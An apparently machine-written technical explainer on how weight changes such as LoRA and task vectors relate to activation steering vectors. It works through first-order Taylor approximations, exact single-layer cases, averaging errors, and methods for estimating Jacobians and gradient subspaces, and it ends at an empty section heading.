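# Weight changes, activation changes and the local tangent structure of trained networks

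## Weights, activations and the first-order approximation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. When the network runs on an input, it computes intermediate values, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Engineers can change what a trained network does by changing its weights, which alters the network for every later input, or by changing its activations during a run. The network's tangent structure connects the two kinds of change. It describes, to first order, which small changes to the current weights move the activations, the outputs or the training loss, and by how much. The calculus is old, but most experiments that test the connection directly date from 2026, and most of them use small models.

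### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The residual stream has 1,600 coordinates at each position in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used for several tests in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023).

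*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts six weight matrices in a transformer layer, four for attention and two for the MLP. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation each matrix performs as Wh + b, where the matrix W multiplies the incoming activation h and a constant vector b, the bias, is added. Without nonlinear functions between them, a series of these steps would reduce to a single step of the same form. The nonlinear functions let the network compute more than that. The effect of a weight change is only approximately linear, both because of these functions and because each layer's weights multiply the previous layer's output.

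Let θ be the vector of all of a network's weights at one moment of training. A saved copy of θ is a checkpoint. Let δ be a change to the weights, so that the altered network has weights θ + δ. Let h(x; θ) be the activation at a chosen layer and token position when the network with weights θ is given input x.

### Directions in weight space and activation space

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. A loss function measures how badly the network does on some examples, and the gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each weight. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase in loss, so the training program moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient there, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this process on a narrower set of examples after the network's general training.

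Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a model such as GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For an input h, the layer then computes Wh + BAh. The number of columns in B is the rank r, and the added term can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed for fine-tuning have a low "intrinsic rank". For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288.

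A year later, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) represented the effect of fine-tuning as a single task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights. Adding this vector to the pre-trained weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it tends to remove the behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the task vector from the original model, and saw the share of toxic outputs fall from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction and not just its size.

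Activation steering makes the corresponding change in activation space by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations at some layer while the model runs. Turner and colleagues obtained one by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Adding a vector built from the word "weddings" at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Later work usually averages over many prompts, computing a contrastive steering vector as the mean activation on one class of prompts, such as true statements, minus the mean on the opposite class.

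Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) point out in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that these methods, though they look different, share the claim that the relevant structure is low-dimensional and locally linear, so that moving along a direction adds, removes or amplifies a behaviour. The original experiments do not settle this claim. Ilharco and colleagues chose the length of their step on held-out data, and Turner and colleagues tuned both the strength and the layer. Success at a tuned strength does not show how the effect grows up to that strength or what happens beyond it.

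### The central relation

To say what a weight change does to an activation, one needs the derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights. They form a matrix, the Jacobian J(x; θ), with a row for each coordinate of the activation and a column for each weight. An entry gives the rate at which one coordinate moves as one weight moves. The first-order Taylor expansion then yields the relation on which the whole subject rests:

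h(x; θ + δ) − h(x; θ) ≈ J(x; θ) δ

The left side is the actual activation shift, and the right side is the pushforward, the shift that the Jacobian predicts. Each coordinate of the pushforward is the sum, over all weights, of the change in the weight times the derivative of that coordinate with respect to the weight.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so doubling the weight change doubles the predicted shift, and two weight changes made together give the sum of their separate predicted shifts. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use this additivity in *First-Order Steering*. They start from several LoRA adapters, each trained for one behaviour with its own strength setting, and take the derivative of a layer's activations with respect to each setting. This gives one activation direction per behaviour, and behaviours can be combined by adding these vectors.

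For one input and one position in GPT-2 XL, the Jacobian of the activation with respect to the weights would have 1,600 rows and about 1.5 billion columns. Its rank is at most 1,600, so the weight changes that leave that activation unchanged to first order span all but at most 1,600 of the dimensions of weight space. Although a weight change determines the first-order shift in the activation, many different weight changes produce the same shift.

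The approximation's accuracy depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the first derivatives change with the weights. Each coordinate of the activation has its own Hessian, and the leading error term grows with the square of the weight change.

A network with a single weight illustrates this numerically. Suppose it computes y = tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At w = 0.5 and x = 1, the output is 0.462 and its derivative with respect to w is 0.786. If w rises by 0.1, the linear rule predicts that the output will rise by 0.0786. It actually rises by 0.0749, so the prediction is about 5% too high, and the second derivative accounts for nearly all of the gap. If w instead rises by 1, the linear rule predicts a rise of 0.786, but the true rise is 0.443. The predicted output would be 1.249, which is impossible because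 tanh is always below 1.

The linear regime is the range of weight changes within which the approximation meets a stated accuracy criterion. If the prediction may exceed the true change by at most 10%, the regime in this example extends to an increase of about 0.19 in w, and a stricter tolerance would shrink it.

### Tangent space and the neural tangent kernel

On a graph of y against w, the network's output is a curve, and the linear rule is the tangent line at w = 0.5. With billions of weights, varying θ produces a curved family of functions, and the first-order approximations around one checkpoint form a flat space, called the tangent space, that touches the family at that checkpoint. The linearised network is linear in the weight change but can be nonlinear in the input. In the tanh example, it computes tanh(0.5x) plus a multiple of the change in w, and this function is still curved in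 x.

Theorists have mostly applied this idea to the network's outputs instead of its hidden activations. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel of that name, which is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs, x and x′. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the tanh example, the kernel for the inputs 1 and −1 is −0.62, so a step that raises the output on one lowers it on the other. The kernel of an ordinary network changes during training, but Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, so one linear approximation taken at the start describes all of training. In the same limit, the change in each hidden activation shrinks towards zero, but the changes together remain large enough for the lower layers to learn.

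The theorem needs strong assumptions, including random initial weights, infinitesimally small training steps, and "lazy" training, in which the weights barely leave their starting values (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025). A pre-trained language model has finite width, and its weights are not random when fine-tuning begins. But fine-tuning often moves the weights only a little, so several researchers expected it to stay in the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encourage this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* by penalizing distance from the pre-trained weights. Without such a penalty, fine-tuning can leave the linear regime, as Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.

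### Three separate questions

The claim that a weight change "corresponds to" a steering vector may mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that the change has a counterpart in activation space for each input, that the same vector is the counterpart for every input, or that directions found at one checkpoint still matter after more training.

For any single input, a weight change always has a matching activation change, found by running both networks and subtracting the original activation from the fine-tuned one at a given layer. Adila, Cooper and colleagues call this difference an "oracle" in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026). Adding it to the original activation at that layer reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly, however large the weight change. But computing it requires the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to predict the effect of fine-tuning.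 How closely the pushforward approximates it, given only the original checkpoint and δ, is an open question.

Matching a weight change with a single vector for all inputs is a stricter requirement than matching it with a separate vector for each input. Xu and colleagues compare the two kinds of change in one layer. A LoRA adapter shifts the layer's output by BAh, which depends on the incoming activation h, while a steering vector shifts it by a constant. Even a rank-one adapter, which can shift the output along only one direction, does so by an amount that varies with the input and may change sign. The tanh network is an extreme case. Under the linear rule, raising w by 0.1 moves the output by about +0.079 when x = 1 and about −0.079 when x = −1. A separate activation change can match the weight change for each input, but these two activation changes average to zero.

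Averaging is the standard way to reduce many shifts to one vector. Kunda and colleagues show that the mean of the per-input derivatives is the best single choice in the least-squares sense, though the fit may still be poor. The mean activation shift is the average, over a set of inputs, of the activation shift that a weight change causes, and its first-order version is the average pushforward. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko propose the average pushforward as a candidate steering vector and leave the question of whether it helps on new examples to experiment. The mean activation shift compares two networks on the same inputs, whereas a contrastive steering vector compares two classes of inputs in one network. The two need not agree, so any similarity between them is an empirical finding.

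The most effective direction for a small weight change can shift during training, as a network with two weights shows. Suppose the network computes y = v·tanh(wx), with v = 1, w = 0.5 and x = 1. The derivative of the output is 0.786 with respect to w and 0.462 with respect to v, so the most effective small change is mostly to w. If training raises w to 1.5 and leaves v at 1, the derivatives become 0.181 and 0.905, and the most effective direction is mostly along v, about 48 degrees from where it was. The linear rule still holds for small enough changes at both checkpoints, but a direction computed at the earlier one works much less well at the later one. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant, so a direction's effect on the outputs does not drift in this way. Real networks have no such guarantee. In a synthetic transformer of about 500,000 weights, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko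 found that the leading directions of a task's gradients turned substantially within 100 training steps.

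## What the mathematics says about weight changes and activation shifts

### Exact cases in a single layer

The first-order relation is an approximation, but some weight changes within a single layer are exactly equivalent to activation shifts, whatever their size. The simplest example is a change to the bias. If training replaces b with b + c, the layer's output changes from Wh + b to Wh + b + c for every incoming activation h, which is the same as adding c as a steering vector at the layer's output.

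The simplest change to the weight matrix, the kind that a rank-one LoRA adapter makes, adds a matrix uvᵀ, the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ:

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

A rank-one weight change uvᵀ moves the output along u by v·h, the dot product of v with the incoming activation h. It therefore acts as a fixed steering vector only across inputs for which v·h is nearly constant.

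If u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), and three inputs give the incoming activations (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (−1, 0.2), then the shifts along u are 1, 0.9 and −1. A steering vector of 0.95u would be off by only 0.05 on each of the first two inputs. The mean shift over all three is 0.3, which is far too small for the first two and has the wrong sign for the third. The square of the mean is less than 10% of the mean squared shift.

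Any change ΔW to the matrix splits in the same way. If h̄ is the mean incoming activation, then

ΔW h = ΔW h̄ + ΔW(h − h̄)

The term ΔW h̄ is the mean activation shift, and ΔW(h − h̄) is the part that a fixed vector misses. A fixed vector reproduces the weight change exactly only if ΔW sends every difference between incoming activations to zero. A change to a bias always meets this condition, because a bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every input.

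### From a wanted shift back to a weight change

Suppose the goal is to move a layer's output by a vector s when the incoming activation is h. The weight change M must satisfy Mh = s. Even for one layer and one input, M is not unique, because adding any nonzero matrix N with Nh = 0 to one solution gives another.

One way to choose is to take the smallest solution, as measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A matrix cannot lengthen a vector by a factor greater than its Frobenius norm, so every solution has a norm of at least ‖s‖/‖h‖. The rank-one matrix

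M₀ = s hᵀ / ‖h‖²

satisfies M₀h = s, because hᵀh = ‖h‖², and its norm is exactly ‖s‖/‖h‖. No solution is smaller. It is also the only one of that size. Any other solution is M₀ + N with Nh = 0, and this condition makes N orthogonal to M₀ when the entries of each matrix are listed as one long vector. The squared norm is then ‖M₀‖² + ‖N‖², which is larger.

The matrix uvᵀ from the example above is the smallest weight edit that shifts the output by (0, 1) when the incoming activation is (1, 0). On the activation (−1, 0.2), it produces the opposite shift, (0, −1). Changing v to (1, 10) gives a shift of (0, 1) on both activations, but the edit is then about ten times as large, and it shifts the output by (0, 1.9) on the activation (0.9, 0.1). No v gives a shift of (0, 1) on all three activations, because the first entry of v must be 1 for (1, 0), and the second entry would then have to be 1 for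 (0.9, 0.1) and 10 for (−1, 0.2). Adding (0, 1) to the bias gives the shift on all three.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use the smallest edit to rewrite a prompt as a weight change. Their subject is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Let A(C, x) be the output of an attention layer at a query token x when the context C comes before it, and let A(x) be the output without the context. The difference δA = A(C, x) − A(x) is what the context contributes. The MLP's first weight matrix W receives this output next. For W to compute without the context what it would compute with it, a weight change M must satisfy M A(x) = W δA, and the smallest such change is

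ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The identity is exact, with no Taylor expansion. In an ordinary transformer, the attention output also passes around the MLP in the residual stream, so a full match also requires adding δA to the MLP's output bias. The context's effect at a layer is therefore a rank-one weight change plus a vector added to the residual stream, which works like a steering vector for that query. Dherin and colleagues computed both changes for every layer of a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems. With the changes applied, the outputs without the context matched the original outputs with it to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same rank-one form.

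This identity by itself is weak evidence that prompting resembles fine-tuning. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Whenever the input to a matrix changes, some change to the matrix would have the same effect. They also give more specific evidence in two results, both about linear regression and not language. For a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, they prove that the implicit update equals one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss. When they fine-tuned the MLP weights of a trained transformer on the examples from the prompt, the gradients pointed in much the same direction as the implicit updates.

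The weight change also depends on the query, because a different query token gives a different A(x) and a different δA. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the context with a single edit, using least squares to fit one matrix to the exact edits for up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer, fitting the matrix to more queries made it more accurate on new ones. They still describe it as an approximation, and their formula suggests that no fixed weight change can represent a context exactly in a general transformer block.

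Researchers face the same choice among edits when they start from a steering vector. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into rank-one edits of individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Each edit has the form λukᵀ, so for an input h it moves the component's output by λ(k·h)u. The paper requires that the edit never move the output in any direction orthogonal to the steering vector, and proves that u must then be parallel to it. This requirement leaves k undetermined, because a fixed vector contains no information about which inputs should receive a large shift.

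Sun and colleagues use an extra criterion to choose k: the edit should have its largest effect on inputs for which the component's output already lies strongly along the steering vector. This makes k proportional to Wᵀ times the steering vector. If W is the identity matrix and the steering vector is (0, 1), then k = (0, 1), and the shifts on (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (−1, 0.2) are in the ratio 0 : 0.1 : 0.2. The smallest edit for (1, 0) instead gives shifts of 1, 0.9 and −1 times the steering vector. Both edits move the output along the steering vector, but by different amounts, and neither adds the same amount for all three inputs, as the steering vector itself would.

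### Steering and fine-tuning a gated MLP

The exact results above concern a single matrix. An MLP has several, with a nonlinear function between them, and here the comparison has to rely on first-order expansions. Adila and colleagues carry it out for the gated MLP used in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. It computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. The matrices W_g and W_u each map the incoming activation to a longer vector, and W_d maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

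Suppose an engineer steers the MLP by adding a small vector Δh to its input. To first order, the output changes by

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

Suppose instead that fine-tuning makes small changes to the three matrices and leaves h alone. The output then changes by

(ΔW_d) m + W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]

The bracketed parts have the same form, except that the steering formula has W_g Δh and W_u Δh where the weight-change formula has ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. The steering formula has no term corresponding to (ΔW_d)m. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering before the MLP cannot account for this term, but steering after the MLP can, because it adds the vector directly to the output.

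This term-by-term comparison proves less than it may seem to, because only the total change in the output affects the rest of the network, and different terms can add up to the same total. The steering formula multiplies Δh by a square matrix. Wherever that matrix is invertible, some Δh produces any given small output change, including (ΔW_d)m. However, the required Δh differs from input to input, so a fixed vector or a simple function of h will usually fail to supply it. In some cases no Δh works at all. For example, if W_d writes only to the first coordinate of the residual stream, steering before the MLP can never change the second coordinate of the MLP's output, while a change to W_d can.

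The matching brackets are also alike only in form. They are equal term by term only if a single Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. Because W_g and W_u each have more rows than columns, there are more equations than unknowns, and generally no Δh solves them for an arbitrary weight change.

Adila and colleagues also argue for steering after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. An adapter on the MLP output reads only that output, while one placed after the block also reads the contributions of attention and earlier layers. They report that in a Llama model the MLP accounted for 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. This figure measures the size of the activations, not how much of the change from fine-tuning passes through the MLP.

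The two positions differ only in the input the adapter receives. The adapter's output is added to the same sum in both cases, so a fixed steering vector, which takes no input, has the same effect in either position. For adapters that depend on the input, the difference can be large. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every input, so an adapter that receives only this output must add the same vector every time, while an adapter after the block can still respond to the input.

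An adapter after the block can't always imitate one on the MLP output, because it receives the MLP's contribution mixed with the rest of the block's output. For linear adapters, Adila and colleagues express the smallest possible relative error as a weighted average of sin²θ, where the angles θ compare how the MLP adapter's shifts and the block outputs vary across a sample of inputs. If each coordinate of the shifts is a linear combination of the coordinates of the block output, the angles are zero and the imitation is perfect.

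Their Proposition 4.1 shows that each method can express functions that the other cannot. Let a block compute h + W₂F(h), where F(h) stands for the MLP's internal features and stays fixed. Fine-tuning W₂ changes how the features are weighted but leaves h unchanged. Steering after the block with a linear map multiplies the entire sum by one matrix, so h and the features change together. Using both methods, one can reach almost any combination Ah + BF(h) by setting the new W₂ to A⁻¹B and steering with a map that multiplies the sum by A. The published proof inverts A − I here instead of A, but the conclusion holds as long as A is invertible.

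In the two-dimensional example that accompanies the proposition, the activation has a single nonzero coordinate z, and the block outputs (z + ReLU(z), 0), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning can change this output to (z + α₁ReLU(z), α₂ReLU(z)), and linear steering can change it to (β₁(z + ReLU(z)), β₂(z + ReLU(z))). The table below gives the first coordinate at two values of z, with an extra row for a fixed steering vector that adds c.

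| Change to the block | Output at z = 1 | Output at z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 + α₁ | −1 |
| Linear steering | 2β₁ | −β₁ |
| Fixed steering vector | 2 + c | −1 + c |
| Fine-tuning and linear steering | γ₁ + γ₂ | −γ₁ |

Linear steering always produces outputs in the ratio 2 to −1, so it can produce 4 and −2 but not 4 and −1. The reverse is true of fine-tuning. Outputs of 4 and −3 require both methods, with γ₁ = 3 and γ₂ = 1. A fixed vector can produce 3 and 0, which neither fine-tuning nor linear steering can produce alone because neither includes a bias.

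Adila and colleagues mostly use "steering" to mean this kind of learned map, whose output depends on the activation. Their first-order equivalence doesn't carry over to a fixed vector. The proposition also holds the features fixed, but fine-tuning all the weights in a model would change both F and the activations that reach the block from earlier layers.

Although the two methods can express different functions, they may start out learning similar things. Adila and colleagues analyse the case in which a linear adapter and a change to W₂ train together from zero. The gradient for each is the matrix of current errors multiplied by a matrix of its inputs, which are the block outputs for the adapter and the features for the weight change. Both therefore begin by moving the output in directions spanned by the errors. The analysis doesn't guarantee that their leading directions coincide, but these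 were closely aligned in the layers of a Llama model that they examined.

### The error from using one vector for every input

Kunda and colleagues address fixed vectors directly. They take the derivative with respect to each LoRA adapter's strength, which by the chain rule is the pushforward of that adapter's weight change. Turning this derivative into a fixed steering vector introduces one error from ignoring curvature and another from ignoring differences between inputs.

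For the curvature error, they apply Taylor's theorem. If s is the vector of strengths, the error in the predicted activation is at most

½ ‖s‖² Σᵢ max ‖Hᵢ‖

Here Hᵢ is the Hessian of the activation's i-th coordinate with respect to the strengths, and the maximum is over the straight line from zero to s. The Hessians are small because they involve only the strengths, not the individual weights. With three adapters, each is a 3 × 3 matrix, however many weights the model has. Evaluating the bound requires the largest curvature anywhere along the line, so derivatives at the original checkpoint are not enough.

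The second error comes from replacing the derivative at each input with the mean derivative over a sample. An input here is the activation vector that the calculation starts from. Kunda and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the sample and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes as the input changes.

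The proof takes two steps. First, for any set of vectors, the mean squared distance from their mean is half the mean squared distance between pairs, counting all ordered pairs. Second, the derivatives at two inputs differ by at most QL, because the derivative changes at a rate of at most Q.

The rank-one example shows how loose the bound can be. There the derivative is (v·h)u, which changes at a rate of 1, so Q = 1. The two activations farthest apart are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2), so L² = 4.04 and the bound is 2.02. The mean squared error around the mean shift of 0.3 is 0.85, which is within the bound. But using no steering vector at all would give an error of 0.94, the mean squared length of the shifts, and that also satisfies the bound.

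Kunda and colleagues designed HeRD-Merging to combine adapters so that fixed vectors can approximate them better. It penalizes a more informative measure, the size of the shifts' covariance matrix divided by the shifts' mean squared length. This ratio is 0 for a bias change, which produces the same shift for every input, and 0.90 for the three activations in the example. HeRD-Merging also penalizes an estimate of the curvature.

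As the weight change gets smaller, the curvature error shrinks with the square of the change and becomes negligible next to the shift, but the averaging error shrinks only in proportion to the shift. A weight change that shifts activations in different directions for different inputs does so at every strength, so the ratio of 0.90 in the example stays the same however small the change is. A weight change can therefore lie well within the linear regime even when no fixed steering vector approximates it usefully.

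### Whether the mean shift has the same effect on the loss

A steering vector might reproduce individual activation shifts badly and still improve the model's performance. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko make a similar claim when they write that the average pushforward of a helpful weight change has "the same first-order effect on the loss" as the change itself. They give no proof, and the claim holds only under conditions they do not list.

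Consider one example, and cut the network at the layer where the steering will take place. At each token position t, let p_t be the pushforward of the weight change, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. By the chain rule, the weight change alters the loss by approximately

Σ_t g_t·p_t + (the direct effect of changed weights after the cut)

Adding p_t to the activation at every position reproduces the sum but not the direct effect of later weights, so all the changed weights must lie before the chosen layer. An ordinary gradient step also changes weights in later layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to compute token probabilities at the end, so changing that matrix changes the weights both before and after any chosen layer.

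Steering at several layers doesn't automatically solve this. The pushforward at a given layer already includes the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers, so adding the full pushforward at each layer would count those changes repeatedly. To first order, one should either add the full pushforward once, after the last changed weight, or add at each layer only the contribution of that layer's own weights. The formula in the appendix to Kunda and colleagues' paper takes the second approach, differentiating each layer's activations with respect to that layer's weights.

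The sum also runs over all token positions. A shift at an early position can affect the loss at the end of the text through attention in later layers. Steering only the last token leaves out the terms for all earlier positions.

If all the changed weights lie before the cut and every position receives its own pushforward, the effects on the loss do agree to first order. The claim concerns the average pushforward, however, and averaging introduces a discrepancy of its own. Treat each position of each example as a separate case, with gradient g and pushforward p. Per case, the weight change alters the loss by the mean of g·p. Steering with the average pushforward alters it by mean(g)·mean(p). The difference is

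mean(g·p) − mean(g)·mean(p)

which is the covariance between the gradient and the shift, summed over the coordinates of the activation. The average pushforward has the same first-order effect on the loss only if this total is zero.

Steering with the mean activation shift can raise the loss even when the weight change that produced the shift lowers it. In the rank-one example, the weight change shifts the three activations along u by 1, 0.9 and −1. Suppose the loss gradients along u are −1, −1 and 3. Multiplying each shift by its gradient gives loss changes of −1, −0.9 and −3, with a mean of −1.63. The mean shift is 0.3 and the mean gradient is 0.33, so steering all three activations by the mean shift raises the mean loss by 0.1.

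The weight change in this example is also close to the one that training would make. If the loss depends on the output only along u, gradient descent on these three cases would add a rank-one matrix whose v lies within 6 degrees of (1, 0). A small enough gradient step always lowers the average loss unless the gradient is zero. This guarantee depends on pairing each case's gradient with that case's own shift. The steering vector isn't guaranteed to lower the loss, because averaging the shifts removes this pairing.

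The covariance vanishes when the weight change shifts every case equally, as a bias change does, or when every case has the same loss gradient. It may also be small if the shifts and gradients vary but are nearly uncorrelated. But on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, the gradient will often point one way when the correct answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no, so the mean gradient is close to zero. Most of the first-order improvement from a weight change then comes from shifting the two groups differently, which a single vector cannot do.

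## How the local tangent structure is estimated

The relations above involve the loss gradient, the Jacobian and the Hessian. For a large model, only the gradient is small enough to store. The Jacobian of one GPT-2 XL activation, for a single input and token position, would take 9.6 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. The Hessian of a model with 500 million weights would take a million terabytes. Researchers therefore multiply these matrices by one vector at a time without writing them out, or work from a small sample of gradients.

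### The effect of one weight direction

Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the pushforward of a weight change exactly, apart from rounding. While running the network, the program calculates each intermediate value and the rate at which that value changes as the weights move along δ. Suppose a layer computes Wh, the weight change alters W by ΔW, and the incoming activation h changes at the rate ḣ because of earlier layers. By the product rule, the layer's output changes at the rate ΔW h + Wḣ. A single run gives the pushforward at every layer and token position.

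The result is called a Jacobian-vector product. *Solving continuum and rarefied flows using differentiable programming* (2025), a paper on fluid simulation, puts the computation required at roughly twice that of running the function alone. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025) gives about the same factor for memory, because the program doesn't have to store intermediate values for a backward pass.

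Training uses reverse mode, or backpropagation, which computes the derivative of one output number with respect to every weight. These derivatives form one row of the Jacobian. A loss is a single number, so it needs only one backward pass, but an activation with 1,600 coordinates would need 1,600. Reverse mode also needs much more memory than forward mode because it has to store the activations from the forward run, as *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) explains.

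Finite differences need only ordinary runs of the network. The one-sided estimate is

[h(x; θ + εδ) − h(x; θ)] / ε

and the symmetric estimate is

[h(x; θ + εδ) − h(x; θ − εδ)] / (2ε)

The error of the one-sided version is proportional to the step size ε. In the symmetric version, the second-derivative terms cancel, which leaves an error proportional to ε². The table compares the methods on the network y = tanh(wx) at w = 0.5 and x = 1, where the true derivative with respect to w is 0.7864.

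| Method | Runs for n directions | Estimate, step 0.1 | Estimate, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | n, each at about twice the usual cost | 0.7864 | 0.7864 |
| One-sided difference | n + 1 | 0.7493 | 0.7828 |
| Symmetric difference | 2n | 0.7855 | 0.7864 |

The one-sided method needs the least compute for many directions because they all share the run at θ. *ZOIF* (2026) uses it to estimate loss gradients without backpropagation when selecting training data. It averages over random directions and, at any finite step size, estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, which generally differs from the true gradient.

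Shrinking the step reduces these errors but magnifies rounding error. The two runs then give nearly equal numbers, so their difference may be mostly rounding error, and dividing by a small ε enlarges that error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5, so the one-sided estimate of the derivative is zero.

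The best step size balances truncation error against rounding error. For one-sided differences, it grows with the square root of the number format's relative rounding error, and for symmetric differences, with the cube root. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) derive the cube-root rule for differences of gradients, and the same argument applies to activations. For a direction of length 1, they recommend a step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic, with a typical error around 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, the best step is around 10⁻¹ and the error around 10⁻².

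Smaller steps worked better in their own experiments. They estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and found clear structure with steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix.

The formula also leaves out rounding of the weights themselves. If a direction of length 1 is spread evenly over 500 million weights, a step of 0.1 along it changes each weight by about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so rounding erases the change unless the network runs with 32-bit weights.

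It is therefore safest to try step sizes across several powers of ten and choose one from the range where the estimate barely changes. Measuring the loss over a similar range of step sizes can locate the linear regime. Forward-mode differentiation needs no step size, but *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) recommends finite differences when memory is very tight, the software handles Jacobian-vector products poorly, or derivatives are unavailable.

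### The task-gradient subspace

To find the directions that matter for a task, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compute the loss gradient on each of m minibatches, small random batches of examples, while holding the weights fixed. They define the task-gradient subspace through the matrix

C = (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

whose leading eigenvectors span it. This matrix has as many entries as the Hessian, but there is a standard way around it. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the m gradients, so that C = GGᵀ/m. The matrix of inner products, K = GᵀG/m, has only m rows and m columns. If a is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, then

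C(Ga) = G(GᵀG/m)a = G(Ka) = λ(Ga)

The vector Ga, a weighted sum of the gradients, is therefore an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue. With 32 minibatches, the calculation reduces to one on a 32 × 32 matrix. The 90% effective rank is the smallest number of leading eigenvalues that add up to at least 90% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the 90% effective rank is 2, because the first two add up to 9 out of a total of 10.

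Each gradient of a 500-million-weight model takes 2 GB in 32-bit numbers, so storing 32 of them takes 64 GB. A random sketch shrinks them by multiplying each gradient g by the same random matrix R, which might have 4,096 rows and independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/4,096. The sketched gradient Rg has 4,096 numbers and takes 16 KB, so all 32 fit into about half a megabyte. Storing R would take 8 TB, so the program generates it in blocks from a random seed or uses a structured matrix that needs less storage.

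A sketch approximately preserves lengths and angles. The inner product of two sketched vectors equals the original inner product on average, with a typical error of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, for perpendicular vectors of length 1. Squared lengths are typically off by about 2%. The sketches are therefore accurate enough to estimate K, its large eigenvalues and the effective rank.

The sketches are not enough to recover the weight directions, because a sketch mixes all the coordinates. To recover a direction, one finds the coefficients a from the sketches, computes the gradients a second time, and adds each one, multiplied by its coefficient, to a running total. This takes 2 GB for each direction. Forward-mode differentiation can also produce a sketch without backpropagation, since each entry of Rg is the derivative of the loss along one fixed random direction, but 4,096 forward-mode runs take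 far longer than one backward pass.

### How sampling can make the rank look low

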